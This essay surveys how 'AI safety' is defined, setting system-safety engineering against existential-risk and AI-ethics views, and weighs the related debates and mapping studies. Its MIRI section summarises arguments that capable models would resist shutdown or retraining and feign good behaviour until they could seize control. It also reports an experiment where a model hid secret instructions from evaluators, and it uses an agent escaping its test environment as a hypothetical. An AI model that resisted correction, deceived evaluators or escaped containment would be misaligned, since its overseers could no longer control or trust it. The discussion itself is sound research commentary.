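Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, wants AI developers to adopt system safety but thinks they have often borrowed its terms without its substance. Khlaaf distinguishes safety requirements from requirements that describe what a system's makers intend. A self-driving car's makers intend it to take the correct lane for a turn. A safety requirement protects others while it does so, for example by forbidding lane changes that would make another driver brake too sharply.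 Khlaaf argues that research on value alignment deals with what makers intend, but a system can do exactly what its makers want and still hurt someone. By this standard, training language models to follow instructions, which the review counts as safety research, is not yet safety engineering.

Another difficulty is measurement. Engineers know roughly how often a hardware component fails, but nobody can yet put reliable probabilities on many of the failures of a machine-learning model, whose design determines how it learns and not what it learns. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), engineers express an acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure, and it is unclear how far AI safety benchmarks achieve anything comparable.

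General-purpose systems make both problems worse. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design, whereas people may use one language model for legal advice, programming and companionship. Khlaaf recommends assessing risk separately for each intended use and describing the conditions under which the system should work. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) likewise combines a broad definition of safety as the absence of harm with a defined use and a threshold for acceptable risk. The review excluded papers on narrow applications, so it tended to omit work of this kind.

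Safety engineers also need to know what happens after a system is deployed. Silva and Oduro found that only 0.8% of the safety papers in their narrower collection used evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% used audits. These figures and the seven papers on real-world testing in the review suggest that system safety is more an example for AI researchers to follow than a description of what most of them already do.

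The comparison is weakest for accidents that leave nobody to learn from them. Kasirzadeh's reply to worries about superintelligence relies on "decades of learning from failures". Such learning would help with the gradual route to catastrophe that her own work describes. It would help much less against a sudden takeover, because engineers would have to get the precautions right before the first failure.

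### What the wide definition would change in practice

Besides the tests, near-miss database and audit bodies, Kasirzadeh proposes that governments require secure data handling and published descriptions of models wherever AI affects safety or rights. Governments would also pay for open-source tools to inspect and monitor AI systems, so that smaller developers and regulators could afford oversight.

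Kasirzadeh expects this programme to bring software engineers, ethicists and people worried about extinction into one coalition. She also argues that regulators could adapt flexible tools from medical-device law, and that companies would have to meet measurable standards instead of making vague pledges to prevent doomsday. She has not tested these claims.

The definition of AI safety affects which reports belong in her proposed database of near misses. Suppose a warehouse robot stops just short of a worker, a bank discovers before launch that its lending model marks down applicants from one ethnic group, and a software agent breaks out of its test environment but staff shut it down before it does any damage. A database for catastrophic risk would include only the report about the agent. One modelled strictly on aviation would include the report about the robot but might exclude the one about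 the lending model. Under the broad definition, all three would be included, and investigators could notice a shared cause, such as developers rewarding a measurable target that differed from what they wanted.

The definition does not specify what counts as a near miss. A robot's distance from a worker is easy to measure, but someone must decide how large a gap in lending scores has to be before the bank reports it. The definition also gives the staff no rule for which report to investigate first. If they go by frequency, they will probably spend most of their time on robots and lending models, whereas going by the worst possible outcome may always put the escaped agent first.

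The same problem arises with money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder can afford only one of two programmes. The first would prevent 20 deaths in warehouses, and the second would slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive. Lowering that chance by one in a billion would save 8 lives on average, so the warehouse programme would be better, but lowering it by one in a hundred million would save 80, so the second would be better. Nobody can measure the real probability well enough to rule out a tenfold error. Counting future generations would favour the second programme much more.

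Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that funders should support work on catastrophe whenever it is the better way to reduce harm, and they suspect that it usually won't be. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years could accept their definition and still give every dollar to preventing extinction. Under the broad definition, work on catastrophe and work on other harms are both eligible for the same fund, but the funder still has to estimate the probability of catastrophe to choose between them.

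## How have existential-risk researchers and AI ethics researchers responded?

Few people in either community seem to have answered the review directly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini come close when they criticise the growing tendency to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Kasirzadeh rebuts two objections she calls frequent, but she doesn't name anyone who holds them. Most objections relevant to the review come from a wider debate, and some are older than the review.

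Hung wrote *Breaking Down AI Safety* (2025) in the month the review came out in a journal, but does not mention the review. Hung accepts that AI safety covers everything from extinction to bias and privacy, but thinks that when international summits discuss all of it at once, participants confuse different risks and engage deeply with none. Hung would keep the summits and add specialised panels and smaller conferences, for example on fair algorithms or the privacy of training data. Hung also holds that AI is dangerous because of how people use it, not in itself. People who fear extinction from AI reject this view.

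### Will present-day fixes carry over?

*The Problem* (2025), an introduction to extinction risk from AI by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in detail that present methods will fail on systems more capable than people. Developers adjust a modern AI model until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it, so they do not know what it will pursue in other circumstances. The instrumental convergence thesis implies that the model would have a reason to resist shutdown or retraining whatever its goals are. Developers can correct a weak system that resists, but a much more capable one could behave well until it had a real chance to take control.

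MIRI compares testing such a system to giving someone power in a board game to find out whether they would abuse real power. Training on human feedback also fails when people can't understand the model's answers they are asked to judge. MIRI concludes that developers would have to solve many problems "on the first critical try".

Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always advanced step by step, but this argument holds only if engineers survive the failures and can recognise them. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether dangerous tendencies appear early, in a weak form. Some of MIRI's own examples suggest that they do. In a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, a model with secret instructions hid them during evaluations and reasoned incompetently about when to lie. Researchers can study this behaviour while it is still harmless, the sort of incremental work Kasirzadeh has in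 mind. MIRI worries that a developer who trains away visible signs of deception may only teach the model to hide them.

MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical capacity to shut down frontier AI projects. It hopes people who don't expect AI to cause human extinction will support this too, because the same capacity could help with smaller accidents, such as a flood of automated misinformation during a health emergency.

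### Does a broad label dilute the cause?

Some existential-risk researchers regret the breadth that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh welcome. According to *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, their community adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to gain legitimacy, because it also covered problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Members later popularised "AI existential safety" to counter the resulting dilution of the term. Others use the blunter "AI notkilleveryoneism".

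If this history is right, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a broad literature partly because existential-risk researchers had set out to broaden it. The blog post's example of this strategy is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 11 papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used to start their snowball sampling.

A broad label can also attract political opponents. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024), Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund called the mixing of existential risk with other issues "totally absurd". According to the blog post, the Trump administration and technology interests have since associated AI safety with "wokeness" and used this to dismiss worries about unemployment, autonomous weapons and extinction. Early work on bias in language models made this easier. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh fear that a narrow label puts off people who doubt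 the risk of extinction. A broad one may put off people who dislike research on bias, but nobody has measured either effect.

Kasirzadeh gives no figures to support her answer that short-term benefits help to sustain long-term funding, and the blog post gives none for dilution. MIRI is less concerned with research money than with a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, because it doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would find a solution in time. Dilution would hurt that cause mainly by drawing away political attention.

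### Are the catastrophes improbable?

In her 2025 article for policy readers, Kasirzadeh calls the catastrophes that worry existential-risk researchers "low-probability", a description those researchers dispute. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. MIRI also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who has called 10% within 20 years a reasonable number and, in April 2024, put the existential threat above 50%. It also cites Jan Leike, who put the probability of an extinction-level catastrophe between 10% and 90% in August 2023, while he led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence.

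Even Hinton's lower figure is high by the standards of safety engineering. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes the limits that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed for nuclear power. His upper bound was about one death a year for every 10,000 people. A 10% chance that everyone dies within 20 years is roughly a 0.5% chance of death a year for each person, about 50 times that bound.

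An obvious weakness of the comparison is that Hinton's number is a personal judgement, not an estimate from known failure rates. Other experts disagree with him, including many in Field's survey. Still, Kasirzadeh's preference for risks that people can already measure makes sense only if catastrophe is unlikely or nobody can yet do much about it, and the review's count of papers doesn't show either.

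### Safety advocates who want a broader coalition

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes several people whose main fear is extinction but who want a broader movement. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, says that his main concern is existential risk but that campaigners must take "side roads" through worries about children and data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First regards lost jobs and surveillance as symptoms of the power of unaccountable investors and executives. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement for every cause would win laws that leave out existential risk.

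Advocates also disagree about how to introduce people to AI risk. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends starting with real incidents, such as deepfake fraud, and then moving to future systems. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, argues for telling people about extinction directly. He thinks most of the public and most policymakers have never heard the case, and that campaigners who worry about seeming respectable are therefore working on the wrong problem.

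Sherman is also a pluralist, but he welcomes people concerned about present harms because they may help to prevent extinction, whereas Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the field to value work on those harms for its own sake. The kind of coalition Sherman wants could succeed without anyone changing the definition of AI safety.

### Objections from AI ethics

In July 2023 the linguist Emily Bender objected to journalists' talk of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. In a post that OODA Loop republished, she called the framing ahistorical because, in her view, the two groups were never one. She describes the safety group as spreading fears inspired by fantasies of all-powerful machines, and the ethics group as addressing harms that people already do in the name of AI. If Bender is right, a shared definition would have to unite the groups for the first time, and ethics researchers could reasonably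 ask what they would gain.

Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, distrusts the word "safety". Torres traces the field to Bostrom, who popularised the study of existential risk. Torres interprets Bostrom's use of that term as covering any event that would prevent a vast future civilisation of digital posthumans. Under that definition, never building superintelligence would also be a catastrophe, and an "aligned" system would be one that brings that civilisation about. Torres calls the traditional aims of AI safety "broadly pro-extinctionist" because a new species would take humanity's place.

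This argument is about the field's founders and does not necessarily apply to an engineer who studies noisy data. It also fits awkwardly with MIRI's current demand for a halt, although MIRI leaves open the possibility of building superintelligence later. But Torres and the existential-risk insider who described the label's history both place the origin of AI safety in the existential-risk community. Their agreement makes Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's engineering lineage more convincing as a proposal for the field than as a history of it.

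Another worry is that AI ethics would lose its concern for power and justice if it were absorbed under a wider safety label. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* (2023), which addresses the British government's plans, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger object to a narrowly technical approach, as Lazar and Nelson do. They point out that engineers who designed seatbelts around the average male body produced cars that were more dangerous for women. They agree with the review on this point, and they too call the path to safety wide and inclusive.

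But Vallor and Luger also ask whether safety should be the highest aim at all. Someone must decide who gets protection, which risks count as high, and whether people should give up justice, rights or democracy for more safety. A broader definition of "safety" does not answer these questions. An algorithm that assigns welfare benefits could be reliable and physically harmless even if the people subject to it had no say in its rules and could not appeal its decisions. Ethics researchers also have some reason for concern about Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's method, because the search they used to argue for breadth did not include terms for fairness.

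### Engineering words without engineering standards

In 2023, Heidy Khlaaf complained that AI developers use the terms of system safety without its substance. Khlaaf and Myers West go further and accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean weakening what the terms require. Their examples include "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its faults, and the "safety case", a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They focus on military AI, where weak standards could lead to the deaths of soldiers and civilians.

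Their deeper complaint is about who sets the acceptable level of risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and society should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have taken over that decision from society, and that they use speculative existential risks and an arms race with China to justify lower standards. In June 2026, Khlaaf made a similar criticism, including of the industry's safety benchmarks, on Computer Says Maybe's podcast series *Computer Says Kill*.

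Khlaaf and Myers West also report Starr's distinction between two ways of valuing risk, societal risk, which concerns events that kill many people at once, and individual risk, which concerns the danger to each person. On the individual scale, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Starr observed that democracies use both scales, while autocracies and armies give too much weight to the societal one. Applied to AI, this would be a reason not to set every priority by the largest possible disaster, even in a field that takes such disasters seriously.

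Their criticism supports Kasirzadeh's call for measurable standards. It also points to a risk in the review's comparison with aviation and medicine. If any research with a safety motive counts as a continuation of system safety, developers can claim the reputation of those professions without meeting their requirements.

### The 2026 mapping study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh turned to the divide itself in their 2026 mapping study. They distinguish four ways in which the two communities deal with each other:

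- Radical confrontation, in which people try mainly to discredit the other side, for instance by attributing bad intentions to the founders of AI safety or by dismissing ethics research as non-technical.
- Disengagement, in which people avoid the disagreement and say they are concentrating on technical work.
- Compartmentalized coexistence, in which the communities share conferences but hold separate sessions and rarely challenge each other.
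- Critical bridging, in which they state what they cannot agree on and work together on selected problems.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the last of these. They grant that confrontation can expose hidden assumptions and power relations, and that it may be better where compromise would weaken regulation. They warn that coexistence lets people invoke the other community's concerns as rhetorical cover without changing their own methods. They would count such borrowing as a failure, which partly answers the worry about absorption. The specialised panels that Hung recommends could have the same problem unless each panel includes both communities.

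They compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, collected up to 9 July 2025, to find problems that could bridge the two fields. The ethics papers were the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018. The safety papers were the review's 383 plus 1,397 more, mainly from 35 laboratories and other organisations. Both authors developed lists of risks and remedies for each field over three rounds. One of them then read every title and abstract, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three categories from its own field's list. The same author also categorised papers using both lists, which showed where a paper from one field dealt with a topic associated with the other.

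This exercise turned up seven similar categories of risk. In most of them the two fields study the same problem for different reasons:

| Shared problem | Typical concern in AI ethics | Typical concern in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explanations that people can use to contest a decision | Understanding and controlling what happens inside a model |
| Benchmarks | Whether tests capture fairness | Whether tests reveal misuse, weak performance or loss of control |
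| Governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability throughout a system's life |
| Data transparency | Provenance, copyright and abusive content | Memorisation and generalisation |
| Shifts in data | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |

Other topics belong almost entirely to one field. Surveillance of workers by algorithms, environmental inequality, and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions get much attention only in ethics papers, while self-improving agents, collusion between AI systems, and models whose written reasoning misrepresents how they reach an answer are mostly confined to safety papers. Ethics researchers also often involve affected people in design and research, but such participatory methods are almost absent from AI safety. This difference matters for the pluralist field the review advocates, because two communities can work on the same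 problem and still disagree about whose testimony counts as evidence.

The ranking of risk types also changed with the larger collection. Noise and outliers were the largest type in the review, but system misspecification came first in the mapping study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had revised the categories between the two studies, so the added laboratory papers may explain only part of the change. The review's ranking therefore depended on its selection of papers, its categories, or both.

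### Are the fields growing closer?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the two fields year by year. The similarity rose over time, mainly because safety papers moved toward the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. A change in sources could also have contributed, because the review's search ended in November 2023 and every later safety paper comes from the newer, laboratory-based collection. Researchers in both fields also now write about language models, which would make their abstracts more similar even if their aims had not changed.

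The study has other limits. Only one person annotated the papers, so there is no way to measure how often two readers would agree. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned papers to a field largely by where they found them, and deliberately left out "sociotechnical AI safety", the work most likely to connect the fields. Bo and colleagues, who cite the four modes, used four research areas in their own survey because some disciplines don't fit the two-way division. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also set aside funding, philosophical disagreements and blog forums, which may divide people more than research topics do.

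Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration instead of topics, using their conference papers to build a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers each and linking those who had written together. They found that 83.1% of all links stayed within one field, compared with 73.5% of links involving a safety author and 68.2% of links involving an ethics author. These three percentages are exactly consistent with a calculation that used only two groups. Yet Roytburg and Miller class 51% of the authors as mixed, so they probably left these people out or assigned each of them to one field. If they left them out, the 83.1% figure omits the researchers who most clearly work across the divide. The separation is still substantial, because about half of the links between two groups of this size would stay within a field by chance.

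Roytburg and Miller have weaker evidence that the connection is fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields, but the figure is still 52.9% when the field labels are shuffled at random. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few researchers have very many co-authors. The distance between researchers is better evidence of division. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled.

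The two studies are compatible, since researchers can work on the same problem without writing together. Roytburg and Miller infer that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Co-authorship data alone can't establish that, because they don't show what people read or why they avoid a collaboration. Roytburg and Miller propose joint benchmarks that test a model for both fairness and resistance to manipulation, and conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together. Requiring co-authorship would create more links between the fields, but co-authors could still divide a paper into a fairness half and an alignment half, an arrangement that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalized coexistence.
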